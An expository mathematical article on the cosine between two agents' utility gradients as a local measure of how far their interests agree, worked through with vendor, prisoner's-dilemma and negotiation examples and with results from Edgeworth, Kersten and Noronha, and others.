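# The cosine between agents' utility gradients as a local measure of alignment

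## Utilities, joint states and gradients

The gradient cosine measures how far the interests of two agents agree in their current situation. An agent here is anything that has preferences and can act on them, such as a person, a firm or a program trained to pursue a goal. A small change to the situation may help or harm an agent, and there is usually one direction of change in which the agent gains fastest. The gradient cosine is the cosine of the angle between the two agents' directions of fastest gain. It ranges from −1, when the directions are exactly opposite, to +1, when they coincide.

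Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several agents do. Game theorists have names for two extremes of alignment. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome, so they are fully aligned. An example is two drivers who meet on a road without traffic rules and need only pick the same side. In a *constant-sum game*, two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss and they are fully opposed. Nearly all cases of interest lie between these extremes. It is not obvious what number should describe them, and this is the question behind the measure.

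Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give an example that mixes agreement and conflict. Two hot-dog vendors in a beach town each choose daily between the airport, with 80 customers, and the beach, with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and if they choose the same site they split its customers equally. Kalai and Kalai point out that any two-player game is the sum of a team game and a zero-sum game (a constant-sum game whose total is zero). In this unique decomposition, both players receive the average of their two payoffs in the team game, and each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's in the zero-sum game.

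| Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Profits of 1 and 2 | Team part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport | Beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach | Airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach | Beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

So the mixture is the general case, and each extreme is a special case in which one of the two parts is constant. But the split produces two tables and no rule for weighing one against the other. It also adds one player's dollars to the other's, which makes sense if the vendors can pay each other and much less sense if their payoffs have no common unit.

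### Global and local measures

A single-number measure of alignment is *global* if it depends only on the game, that is, on the available options and the payoffs. It is *local* if it also depends on the strategies the players are using.

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) propose a global measure of alignment between a machine's preferences and those of the person who delegates decisions to it. They list each party's payoffs over all outcomes, subtract a baseline such as the average, and divide by the size of what is left, because adding a constant to payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the preferences they represent. Alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the two adjusted lists. It equals 1 if and only if the preferences are identical, and 0 if and only if they are opposite.

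The same formula applies to the vendors, whose average profits over the four outcomes are 315 and 105. With equal weight on each outcome and Euclidean distance, the adjusted lists are about 1.44 apart. This gives an alignment of 0.28 for the whole game, regardless of where the vendors are standing.

Sourbut and colleagues defend leaving actual play out of the measure. In their view, the outcome of a game does not change how far the players' preferences agree. They want to keep alignment separate from capability, meaning how well the players pursue their preferences. Capability helps determine which outcomes occur, so a measure that counted only the likely outcomes would mix the two.

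As an argument about preferences taken whole, this seems right. But look at the table again. If both vendors are at the airport, a move to the beach by either of them raises both profits. If both are at the beach, a move to the airport by either of them raises one profit and lowers the other. The preferences are the same in both cases, yet they agree about the next move in one case and clash over it in the other, and the figure of 0.28 cannot register the difference. Global measures must also reckon with outcomes that nobody expects. Add a fifth row in which both vendors somehow win $10,000, give it the same weight as the others, and the score rises from 0.28 to 0.98. (A user of the formula may give such a row a smaller weight, but then has to decide how small.)

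The gradient cosine is local, so it can differ between the airport and the beach, but it gives no information about outcomes far from the current one.

### Joint states and efficient states

An agent's *utility* is a function that assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for situations the agent prefers. An agent whose choices among gambles satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice maximises the expected value of such a function. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

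The *joint state* is the list of all variables that the agents' utilities depend on, such as everyone's actions. Each agent normally controls only some of these variables, but its utility also depends on others. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) defines a game similarly. Each player has a loss, which is a utility with its sign reversed, and all the losses are functions of the same list of parameters, with each player controlling part of the list. The players may be neural networks and the parameters their adjustable weights. The definition also requires each loss to be twice differentiable.

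That last condition matters, because a gradient describes small changes and there is no small change from the airport to the beach. The standard remedy is to let the players randomise. Suppose that vendor 1 goes to the beach with probability p and vendor 2, independently, with probability q. The joint state is then the pair (p, q). Weighting each of the four outcomes by its probability gives the expected profits:

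u₁ = 120 + 480p + 120q − 420pq

u₂ = 40 + 40p + 160q − 140pq

Setting p and q to 0 or 1 reproduces the table. Between those values, the joint state can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and the expected profits can serve as the vendors' utilities.

A joint state is *efficient* (or Pareto efficient) if no other state makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The state with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport is efficient, because vendor 1 earns 600 there and less in every other state. The state with both at the beach is inefficient, because if each vendor went there with probability 0.9 instead of 1, their expected profits would rise from 300 and 100 to 319.80 and 106.60. Efficiency does not require a common unit, because it does not involve adding one agent's utility to another's. In a constant-sum game every state is efficient, because neither agent can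 gain except at the other's expense.

### Gradients and directions

The utility u₁ = 3x + 4y rises by 3 for each unit increase in x with y fixed, and by 4 for each unit increase in y with x fixed. The *gradient* of a utility, usually written ∇u, is the list of these rates, one for each variable of the joint state. Here it is (3, 4). The gradient of a linear utility like this one is the same at every state, but in general the gradient varies from state to state.

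A list of numbers like (3, 4) is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow that runs 3 units along the x-axis and 4 along the y-axis. Its *length* follows from Pythagoras's theorem: √(3² + 4²) = 5. The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, so that (3, 4) · (1, 2) = 3 + 8 = 11. It also has a geometric meaning. If θ is the angle between vectors a and b, then

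a · b = (length of a) × (length of b) × cos θ.

The dot product is therefore positive when the angle is less than 90 degrees, zero at a right angle, and negative beyond it.

Moves can go in any direction, not only along the axes. Strang and Herman, in *Essential Concepts*, define a *directional derivative* as the derivative of a function in the direction of a given unit vector. It is the rate of change per unit of distance in that direction, and it equals the dot product of the gradient with the unit vector. For u₁ = 3x + 4y, the gradient is (3, 4), so a unit move along x, in the direction (1, 0), raises the utility by 3. A unit move in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises it by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and the reverse move lowers it by 5. A unit move in the direction (−0.8, 0.6), perpendicular to the gradient, changes it by −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.

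The gain of 5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) is the largest that any unit move can produce. Course notes from Wichita State University contain the proof. Since the direction has length 1, the geometric formula gives a rate of change equal to the length of the gradient times cos θ, where θ is now the angle between the gradient and the move. The cosine is largest when θ is zero, where it equals 1. So the gradient points in the direction of fastest increase, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction.

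This is what makes gradients useful for comparing agents. Back to the vendors, whose gradients list first the rate for p and then the rate for q:

∇u₁ = (480 − 420q, 120 − 420p)

∇u₂ = (40 − 140q, 160 − 140p)

With both vendors at the airport, p and q are zero and the gradients are (480, 120) and (40, 160). Every entry is positive because each vendor gains when either of them shifts towards the beach, and the dot product is 38,400. With both at the beach, the gradients are (60, −300) and (−100, 20). Each vendor now gains a little from its own presence there and loses much more from the other's, and the dot product is −12,000. The gradient cosine has the same sign as the dot product but does not depend on the lengths of the gradients. It is about 0.47 at the airport and −0.38 at the beach.

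Some methods for training AI systems use a local test of this kind. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) presents FCGrad, an algorithm for an agent with both an individual and a collective objective. The parameters of the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, represent the joint state. The algorithm computes the gradient of each objective at the current parameters and takes their dot product. If the result is zero or positive, the algorithm moves the parameters along a weighted sum of the two gradients. If it is negative, the algorithm takes the gradient of whichever objective currently has the lower value, removes the component that opposes the other gradient, and moves the parameters along the remainder. The test uses only the gradients at the current parameters, and the dot product may have a different sign after the update.

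### The first-order approximation

Everything that a gradient implies about actual changes in utility rests on one approximation. Close to any given state, a smooth function behaves almost like a linear one, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Write s for the joint state and v for a move away from it. Then

u(s + v) = u(s) + ∇u(s) · v + remainder.

The utility after the move equals the utility before it, plus the gain predicted from the gradient, plus an error. The first two terms together are the *first-order approximation*. Boyd's *Derivative, Gradient, and Lagrange Multipliers* states that when the move is small, the error is very small. Here "very small" means that the ratio of the error to the length of the move goes to zero as the move shrinks. The predicted gain shrinks only in proportion to the move, so unless it is zero, it outweighs the error once the move is short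 enough. Its sign then determines whether the agent gains or loses.

For a linear utility, the remainder is zero for a move of any length. With u₁ = 3x + 4y, a move of 200 units along x and −100 along y changes the utility by exactly 600 − 400 = 200.

The vendors' utilities are not linear, because they contain terms in pq. If both vendors start at the airport and p and q each rise by 0.1, the gradient (480, 120) predicts that vendor 1 gains 48 + 12 = 60 dollars. The true gain is 55.80, so the remainder is −4.20. If p and q each rise by 1 instead, which takes both vendors to the beach, the predicted gain is 600 dollars and the true gain is 180. The remainder is then −420, a hundred times as large for a move ten times as long.

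The 420 in that error is the coefficient of pq in vendor 1's utility. It is also the rate at which the gradient changes, since the first entry of ∇u₁ falls from 480 to 60 as q goes from 0 to 1. This rate is called the *curvature*. Doubling it would double the remainder for the same move, and the remainder also grows with the length of the step.

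## What the cosine between two utility gradients says

Write g₁ and g₂ for the utility gradients of two agents at the same joint state, and θ for the angle between them. The geometric formula for the dot product, rearranged, gives the gradient cosine:

cos θ = (g₁ · g₂) / (length of g₁ × length of g₂)

At the airport, the vendors' gradients have lengths of about 494.8 and 164.9, and their cosine of 0.47 means the angle between them is about 62 degrees. At the beach, the cosine is −0.38 and the angle is about 113 degrees.

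The cosine is undefined if either gradient is zero. An agent at the peak of its own utility has a zero gradient, so it has no direction of fastest gain to compare with the other agent's.

### Three readings of the number

There are three ways to describe a gradient cosine in words. All of them rely on the first-order approximation, so they hold only for small moves.

In the first, agent 1 chooses the move and follows its own gradient. A move of length e in that direction is the vector e × g₁ / (length of g₁). Its dot product with g₂ is the change in agent 2's utility:

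change in u₂ ≈ e × (g₁ · g₂) / (length of g₁) = e × (length of g₂) × cos θ

Agent 2 can gain at most e times the length of g₂ from a move of length e. The cosine is therefore the fraction of that maximum that agent 2 gets when agent 1 picks the direction. At the airport, a move of length 0.01 along vendor 1's gradient earns vendor 1 about $4.95 and vendor 2 about $0.78, which is 47% of the $1.65 that vendor 2 would have earned from its own best direction. If vendor 2 picks instead, vendor 1 also gets 47% of its maximum, or $2.33. When the cosine is negative, the agent that didn't pick loses an amount equal to that fraction of its maximum gain.

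In the second reading, the cosine is the correlation between two agents' utility changes when chance moves the joint state slightly. Suppose the random move (a, b) favours no direction, so that a and b average zero, have the same variance σ² and are uncorrelated. If the agents' gradients are (3, 4) and (0, −5), the move changes their utilities by 3a + 4b and −5b. The product of these changes is −15ab − 20b², which averages −20σ² because ab averages zero. Each change has a standard deviation of 5σ. Since both changes average zero, their correlation is their average product divided by the product of their standard deviations, which is −20σ² / 25σ² = −0.8, the same as the cosine between the gradients.

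The correlation equals the cosine whatever the values of σ and the nonzero gradients. The average product is σ² times the dot product of the gradients, and each standard deviation is σ times the length of a gradient, so σ cancels. *Max Cut with Small-Dimensional SDP Solutions* (2026), a paper on an optimisation problem, relies on the same identity for normally distributed random vectors and fixed vectors of length 1. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one quantity that a linear prediction from the other accounts for. With a cosine of 0.5, a linear prediction from agent 1's gains and losses under random moves accounts for only a quarter of the variance in agent 2's.

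One can also ask how often two agents would cast the same vote on a random move. Start with a joint state of two variables and draw the line through the current state perpendicular to g₁. Agent 1 gains from moves to one side of this line and loses from moves to the other. A second line, perpendicular to g₂, does the same for agent 2. The lines cross at the same angle as the gradients and cut the plane into four wedges. Agent 1 alone gains in a wedge θ degrees wide, and agent 2 alone gains in another of the same width. Two wedges remain, each 180° − θ wide. Both agents gain in one and both lose in the other. A random move is equally likely to point anywhere on the circle, so

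chance that the agents agree = 2 × (180° − θ) / 360° = 1 − θ / 180°

The formula also holds for more than two variables, because only the part of the move in the plane of the two gradients affects either utility, and its direction within that plane is again uniformly random. *G-Net* (2025), a paper on neural networks, contains a short proof along these lines. *An elementary and unified proof of Grothendieck's inequality* (2017) gives the probability of each of the four wedges separately. The result is old in statistics and appears in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) as Sheppard's formula.

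| Gradient cosine | Angle | Agent 2's gain from agent 1's best move, as a share of its own best | Chance that they agree on a random move | Chance that both gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 90% | 86% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 0 | 90° | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| −0.8 | 143° | −80% | 20% | 10% |

Two agents with a cosine of 0.5 agree on two random moves in three, and two with a cosine of 0.9 still disagree on one in seven, so the cosine should not be read as a rate of agreement. These proportions don't depend on the number of variables, but the size of the utility changes does. With n variables, a random move typically changes a utility by about 1/√n of what the best move of the same length would, which is a thousandth for a million variables. Both the correlation and the chance of agreement change if random moves favour some directions over others.

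### Negative cosines and mutual gain

Two agents can both gain from the same move even when the cosine is negative, though people most often misread the measure as ruling this out. The last row of the table shows that at a cosine of −0.8, one random move in ten helps both agents.

The gradients (3, 4) and (0, −5) are such a case. Agent 1 gains whenever 3x + 4y rises, and agent 2 gains whenever y falls. The move (1, −0.1) raises agent 1's utility by 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 and agent 2's by 0.5. The directions that benefit both agents run from just below the x-axis to about 37° below it. In general, these directions form a wedge 180° − θ wide. The width is zero only when θ is 180°, so, to first order, mutual gain is impossible only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

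A negative cosine does imply that each agent's favourite small move harms the other. That is a real form of conflict, and it may be the one that matters in a negotiation where each side pushes for its favourite. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* uses "conflict" for any negative dot product between the individual and the collective gradient, but the correction that FCGrad then makes leaves a nonzero gradient only if the two are not exactly opposed. With (3, 4) as the gradient to correct and (0, −5) as the other, the correction leaves (3, 0). A unit move in that direction raises the first utility by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The direction lies on the edge of the band of directions that help both agents, and turning it slightly downwards would bring it inside.

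The vendors at the beach are another example, with a cosine of −0.38. Neither wants to be the one who leaves. But the band is about 67 degrees wide, and it contains every small change in which both vendors shift towards the airport, neither by more than five times as much as the other. This is why both profits rose when each vendor went to the beach with probability 0.9 instead of 1.

The misreading is somewhat understandable when the cosine is close to −1. At −0.99, the band of directions in which both agents gain is only 8 degrees wide, and about one random move in 44 falls inside it. The gains are also small. The middle of the band is at an angle of θ/2 to each gradient, so moving in that direction gives each agent a fraction cos(θ/2) of its best possible gain. No other direction gives both agents a larger fraction. The fraction is 87% for a cosine of 0.5 and 32% for −0.8, but only 7%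 for −0.99.

### Opposition and efficient compromises

The economist Francis Edgeworth described most of this geometry in 1881, in *Mathematical Psychics*. He considered two people whose interests depend on two quantities that neither may change without the other's consent, such as the wages Robinson Crusoe pays Friday and the labour Friday gives in return. At any contract, each person has a *line of indifference*, along which a small step brings no gain, and a perpendicular *line of preference*, which runs along the gradient. Both will consent to move in any direction on the favourable side of both lines of indifference. They stop where those lines coincide and their preferences point in opposite directions. Edgeworth called the set of such points the contract curve.

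Kersten and Noronha (1998), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*, turned the angle itself into a classification. They treat every possible offer in a two-party negotiation as a point whose coordinates are the issues, and distinguish these relations between the parties at an offer:

- *local strict opposition*, if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions (a cosine of −1);
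- *local strong opposition*, if the angle is obtuse (a negative cosine);
- *local weak opposition*, if the angle is acute or right (a cosine of zero or more).

Strict opposition is thus the extreme case of strong opposition. Any weaker opposition is *nonstrict*, and both parties can gain by moving the offer in some direction. Each relation is *global* if it holds at every feasible offer.

Early in a negotiation, there may be no single offer under discussion, so Kersten and Noronha define *offer-pair opposition*, which compares the two parties' gradients, each taken at that party's own latest offer. A negative dot product again counts as strong opposition and a positive one as weak. This may help the parties plan their concessions, but because the gradients describe changes from different starting points, the result doesn't identify a band of directions that would improve an offer for both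 parties.

Their Theorem 1 connects opposition with efficiency. An offer in the interior of the feasible set, where small changes in every direction are possible, is efficient if and only if the parties are in strict opposition there. One half of this follows from the band: if the opposition is not strict, some small change helps both parties, so the offer is not efficient. (The theorem leaves aside offers at which a gradient is zero.)

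The other half depends on the shape of the utilities. Kersten and Noronha ask for a convex feasible set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and for "convex/concave utility functions". That second phrase is too loose. The argument works if both utilities are concave, which means that the first-order approximation never underestimates the utility after a move. An actual gain then requires a predicted gain. When the gradients are exactly opposite, a predicted gain for one party is a predicted loss for the other, and so an actual loss. (A weaker condition, quasiconcavity, also suffices: the offers that a party finds at least as good as any given offer must form a convex set.)

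The theorem can fail for convex utilities. Let u₁ = x + y² and u₂ = −x + y². At (0, 0) the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are exactly opposed, yet a move of 0.1 along y raises both utilities by 0.01. Kersten and Noronha also define strict opposition as the case where, among nearby offers, one party can gain only if the other loses, and they take this to be equivalent to opposite gradients. This example satisfies the gradient condition but not the other one. Edgeworth had been more careful, noting that a point on his curve may be a minimum instead of a maximum.

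The rule is different at the boundary of the feasible set, because some changes are impossible there. Under the same assumptions about shape, an offer on the boundary is efficient if some weighted sum of the two gradients, with no negative weights, points straight out of the set. Any permitted change has a zero or negative dot product with that outward direction. The weighted sum of the parties' gains is therefore zero or negative, so the parties cannot both gain.

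The vendors have an efficient state of this kind. With vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, the gradients are (480, −300) and (40, 20), and the cosine is +0.52, the opposite of what the interior rule would suggest. Every direction that improves both vendors' profits requires vendor 1 to go to the beach more often, but it already goes there with probability 1. A positive cosine therefore doesn't guarantee an available joint gain when a constraint rules out the improving directions. Vendor 1's gradient plus 15 times vendor 2's is (1080, 0), which points out of the feasible set. The vendors' profits are not concave, so this alone would not prove that the state is efficient.

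Further results extend the local classification to the whole negotiation. If both utilities are linear, the gradients are the same everywhere, so strict opposition at one offer means strict opposition at all of them, and every feasible offer is efficient. Two other theorems apply when each party consistently wants more of an issue or consistently wants less of it, and no issue leaves both parties indifferent. Strict opposition at a single interior offer then implies strong opposition everywhere, because the parties must want opposite changes on every issue at that offer, and by assumption they want the same changes at every other offer. Weak opposition at even one offer therefore rules out efficient offers in the interior. In that case, Kersten and Noronha advise the parties to find out which constraints are limiting them and whether they can relax them.

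The main example is a negotiation between a trade union and a company's management over a salary and the number of widgets workers must produce before they earn a bonus. The union wants a high salary and a low threshold, and the management wants the reverse. An analyst who works for the union has estimated the union's utility but knows little about the management's. He guesses that the management would pay between $0.30 and $3 in salary for each widget added to the threshold. By Theorem 1, the two parties' gradients must be exactly opposite at an efficient interior deal, so both parties must have the same rate of exchange between salary and widgets. The analyst's estimate and guess together therefore place all such deals between about 1,980 and 4,450 widgets.

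The parties settle on $4,700 and 3,300 widgets. At that point, according to the union's estimated utility, the union needs about $0.74 for each extra widget. If management would pay at most the same amount, the settlement is efficient. If management would pay up to $3, the cosine is about −0.82, with salary and widgets both measured in thousands, and the band of directions that benefit both sides is about 35 degrees wide. Both sides would then gain from adding 100 widgets and $150, even though they are strongly opposed.

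### Finding improving directions through a mediator

Efficient settlements seem to be uncommon in practice. Kersten and Noronha cite an experiment in which only 10% of 90 pairs of negotiators reached one. In a version of their own story where the management's utility makes the settlement inefficient, the analyst eventually learns that utility as well and proposes deals that are better for both sides, but neither side accepts them. The management team cannot say exactly how it trades salary against widgets, so it doubts the analyst's figures. Kersten and Noronha think such reluctance is often rational, because reopening a settled negotiation takes time and puts existing gains at risk.

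A mediator who looks for joint gains during the talks avoids part of this problem, if the parties don't have to write down their utilities first. *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model over Continuous Issues* (Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen, 1999) presents such a procedure for two parties. The mediator asks relatively simple questions and proposes compromises that benefit both. The parties reveal little private information, and under fairly general assumptions the procedure ends in an efficient agreement. *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2001) extends the approach to several parties.

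The question in *Method of Improving Directions* is simply which of two alternatives a participant prefers. *Mediation Process Tasks in Preference Identification* lists the steps that Joint Gains, the researchers' software, takes with the answers:

1. It treats some initial alternative as the current one.
2. Each participant makes a series of pairwise comparisons, from which the software identifies that participant's most preferred direction of change.
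3. The software calculates a jointly improving direction.
4. Through more comparisons, each participant identifies the alternative it likes best along that direction.

A mediator can find the direction of an agent's gradient by asking it to compare small moves of equal length, because the agent prefers the move that makes the smaller angle with its gradient. When there are two issues, each answer places the gradient on one side of the line midway between the two moves. Well-chosen moves halve the range of possible directions each time, so ten answers can in principle narrow 360 degrees to less than half a degree. Real answers are less exact. The management team in Kersten and Noronha's story could not decide between two of the alternatives the analyst showed it, and a mediator who asks about very small changes will often run into this difficulty.

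The fourth step determines how far to move in the chosen direction, because the gradients guarantee a joint gain only for a sufficiently small move and don't show how small. If each participant's utility rises to a single peak along that direction and then falls, both gain all the way to the nearer peak. The mediator can safely make that point the new current alternative and start again.

In the second step, the mediator learns only the direction of each gradient, not its length, and the gradient cosine and the band require nothing more. Kersten and Noronha extend this idea to people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent such preferences, but a person who has them may still have a direction in which they would most like to move from any given offer, and the angle between two parties' directions still makes sense.

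Edgeworth left open which direction within the band the agents take. He supposed that some "unknown principle of compromise" fixes the ratio between the sines of the angles that the joint path makes with the two preferred directions. If the ratio is 1, the path runs midway between the gradients, and each agent gets the same fraction of its best possible gain. When both vendors are at the airport, they follow this path by moving towards the beach at equal rates. Per unit of distance, vendor 1 gains about $424 and vendor 2 about $141, which is 86% of the maximum for each.

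The equal-directional-derivative method, presented in 2009 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, uses a different standard of fairness. It searches for a direction in which both utilities rise at the same rate. For two issues, this direction is perpendicular to the difference between the gradients, g₁ − g₂. For (3, 4) and (0, −5), it is (3, −1), and each agent gains about 1.58 per unit of distance. This is also the middle of the band because the gradients have equal lengths.

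The two standards pick different directions for the vendors at the airport. Their gains are equal in the direction (1, 11), where vendor 2 does nearly all the moving and each vendor gains about $163 per unit of distance. Compared with the middle direction, vendor 1 gains $261 less and vendor 2 gains $22 more. Equalizing gains also requires the two utilities to share a unit, which cannot be determined from answers to pairwise comparisons. Taken literally, the rule can also fail when agents agree fully on which direction is best. If two agents have the gradients (1, 0) and (2, 0), their cosine is 1, but their gains are equal only for moves along the second variable, which benefit neither agent.

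## The whole state or each agent's own controls

A mediator can propose a change to every variable of the joint state at once, but agents who act separately can each change only the variables they control. Alignment can therefore refer to whether the agents agree on where the whole state should move, or to whether one agent gains or loses when the other changes its own variables to benefit itself. The gradient cosine measures the first, because it compares the full gradients. The second requires comparing *own-control gradients*, the parts of the two utility gradients that belong to the variables one particular agent controls. For vendor 1, who controls p, these are the first entries of ∇u₁ and ∇u₂.

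### How the dot product divides

One can sort the terms of a dot product by who controls each variable. If two agents control all the variables between them, then

g₁ · g₂ = (product over agent 1's variables) + (product over agent 2's variables)

Each part has a meaning of its own. Suppose agent 1 climbs its own utility by changing only its own variables, at speeds equal to the entries of its own-control gradient. Agent 2's utility then changes at a rate equal to the first part. The second part is the rate at which agent 1's utility changes when agent 2 does the same. (A variable that a third party controls would add another part, which depends on neither agent's behaviour.)

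With both vendors at the airport, the parts are 480 × 40 and 120 × 160. Both equal 19,200, and each vendor helps the other by pursuing its own profit. With both at the beach, each part is −6,000. With vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, the gradients are (480, −300) and (40, 20), so the parts are 19,200 and −6,000. Their sum is positive, and so is the cosine, but the positive part comes from a move by vendor 1 that the boundary rules out. The only self-interested move left is for vendor 2 to go to the beach as well, where it would earn $20 more and vendor 1 would earn $300 less.

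A simpler example shows the same asymmetry without any boundary. Let u₁ = x − y and u₂ = x + y, with agent 1 in control of x and agent 2 in control of y. The gradients are (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the gradient cosine is 0. Agent 1 wants to raise x, which also helps agent 2, but agent 2 wants to raise y, which hurts agent 1. If both act at unit speed, agent 2 gains at a rate of 2, while agent 1 gains nothing because the rise in y cancels the benefit of the rise in x.

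If the controls are swapped, so that agent 1 controls y and agent 2 controls x, agent 1 lowers y, which hurts agent 2, and agent 2 raises x, which helps agent 1. The agent that was helped before the swap is now harmed, and the other is now helped, yet the gradient cosine is still 0 because its formula doesn't depend on who controls which variable. It is also 0 when u₁ = x, u₂ = y and each agent controls its own variable, so that neither can affect the other. The cosine is the same whichever agent is listed first, and no number with this symmetry could fully separate these cases.

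Dividing each part by the lengths of the two own-control gradients in it gives an *own-control cosine*. For an agent with a single variable, this cosine is just a sign, +1 or −1, and is undefined if either entry is zero. For an agent that controls many variables, such as the weights of a neural network, it can take any value between −1 and +1.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. A player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Let p and q be the probabilities with which player 1 and player 2 cooperate. The expected payoffs and their gradients are

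u₁ = 1 − p + 4q − pq

u₂ = 1 − q + 4p − pq

∇u₁ = (−1 − q, 4 − p)

∇u₂ = (4 − q, −1 − p)

| State | Utility of each player | ∇u₁ | ∇u₂ | Gradient cosine | Gain of each player per unit rise in both p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection (p = q = 0) | 1 | (−1, 4) | (4, −1) | −0.47 | 3 |
| p = q = 1/2 | 2.25 | (−1.5, 3.5) | (3.5, −1.5) | −0.72 | 2 |
| Mutual cooperation (p = q = 1) | 3 | (−2, 3) | (3, −2) | −0.92 | 1 |

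At every state, raising player 1's own control, p, lowers u₁ at a rate between 1 and 2 and raises u₂ at a rate between 3 and 4. The signs are always opposite, so player 1's own-control cosine is −1 everywhere, and by symmetry so is player 2's. The own-control cosine therefore does not distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from a constant-sum game.

At mutual defection, the full gradients instead give a 62-degree band of directions that help both players, with the joint move (1, 1) in the middle. Along that move, each player loses at a rate of 1 from its own cooperation and gains at a rate of 4 from the other's, for a net gain of 3.

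The players are exactly opposed in each variable, but their full gradients are well short of exactly opposed because the players trade at different rates in the two variables. In p, player 1 gives up 1 for every 4 that player 2 gains; in q, player 2 gives up 1 for every 4 that player 1 gains. Each can therefore gain 4 by giving up 1. Their full gradients would be exactly opposed only if the rate of exchange between their utilities were the same in both variables, and then no trade could benefit both players.

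In general, the full cosine is a weighted sum of the own-control cosines. The weight for each agent's variables is the product of the lengths of the two gradients restricted to those variables, divided by the product of the two full gradients' lengths. The weights add up to 1 if both gradients divide their lengths between the agents' variables in the same proportion, and to less than 1 otherwise. At mutual defection, each weight is 4/17 and both own-control cosines are −1, so the full cosine is −8/17, or about −0.47.

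### Why the cosine falls as both players gain

As the players move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, each player's utility triples, while the gradient cosine drops from −0.47 to −0.92. Kalai and Kalai's split of the game into a team game and a zero-sum game explains the drop. In the team game, both players receive the average payoff, 1 + 1.5p + 1.5q − pq. In the zero-sum game, player 1 receives 2.5(q − p) and player 2 receives 2.5(p − q).

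The zero-sum part has the same gradient everywhere, (−2.5, 2.5) for player 1, so the conflict over who should cooperate stays constant. But the gradient of the team part is (1.5 − q, 1.5 − p), which shrinks from (1.5, 1.5) at mutual defection to (0.5, 0.5) at mutual cooperation. The players' common interest in moving further is therefore weaker at mutual cooperation, where they have already received most of the available joint gain.

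For any two utilities, the dot product of the gradients equals the squared length of the team gradient minus the squared length of the zero-sum gradient. At mutual defection, this is 4.5 − 12.5 = −8, and at mutual cooperation it is 0.5 − 12.5 = −12. A low cosine can therefore mean that two agents have done badly at finding changes that benefit both, or that they have already made nearly all of them.

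Other local measures behave differently. The post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* tries two of them on a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who defects gains 1 and the other loses 2. The first is the sum of the players' utilities, which rises by 1 with each player who cooperates. It measures how well the pair is doing, and it would rise just as much if two players with the same interests began making better choices. The second is the covariance between the players' payoffs when they randomise, which is −1 if each defects with probability 1/2 and 0 if neither randomises.

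In the post's game, each payoff is a sum of one term for each player's choice, so this covariance equals the gradient dot product with each term multiplied by the variance of the corresponding choice. Both terms are −2 and both variances are 1/4, which gives −1. Once the choices are certain, the variances are zero and so is the covariance. The players still have opposed interests in a small change, and the gradient cosine is −0.8 at every state of the game.

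The cosine stays constant in that version of the dilemma, but it rises in another. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it goes from −0.92 at mutual defection to −0.47 at mutual cooperation, which reverses the original figures. The direction depends on whether a player gains more by defecting when the other player cooperates. With the original payoffs, a player gains 1 by defecting against a defector and 2 by defecting against a cooperator. With the new payoffs, those gains are 2 and 1. The fall is therefore a feature of one popular set of payoffs and doesn't hold for cooperation in general.

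The boundary also matters at mutual cooperation. The cosine there is −0.92, which leaves a band of directions about 23 degrees wide in which both players would gain. But every direction in the band requires both to cooperate with a probability above 1, so no permitted change helps both. The state is efficient, because the players' utilities add up to 6 there and to less everywhere else in the square. At mutual defection, every direction in the band points into the square and is permitted. Mutual defection is therefore inefficient, even though its gradients are less opposed than those at mutual cooperation.

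### When every agent climbs at once

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, by David Balduzzi and co-authors, has a name for the direction in which the joint state moves if every player acts alone. The *simultaneous gradient* takes, for each player, the gradient of that player's own loss with respect to that player's own parameters, and joins these pieces into one vector. The players then move against it to reduce their losses. With utilities in place of losses, they move along it. In the prisoner's dilemma, its first entry comes from ∇u₁ and its second from ∇u₂:

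simultaneous gradient = (−1 − q, −1 − p)

At p = q = 1/2, this is (−1.5, −1.5), so both players become less cooperative. Player 1's utility changes at the rate

(−1.5) × (−1.5) + 3.5 × (−1.5) = 2.25 − 5.25 = −3

The 2.25 is player 1's gain from its own move, and the −5.25 is its loss from player 2's move. The same is true for player 2, so both players lose even though each changes its own probability in the direction that helps it. A step of 0.01 times the simultaneous gradient lowers each probability from 0.5 to 0.485 and each player's utility from 2.25 to about 2.22.

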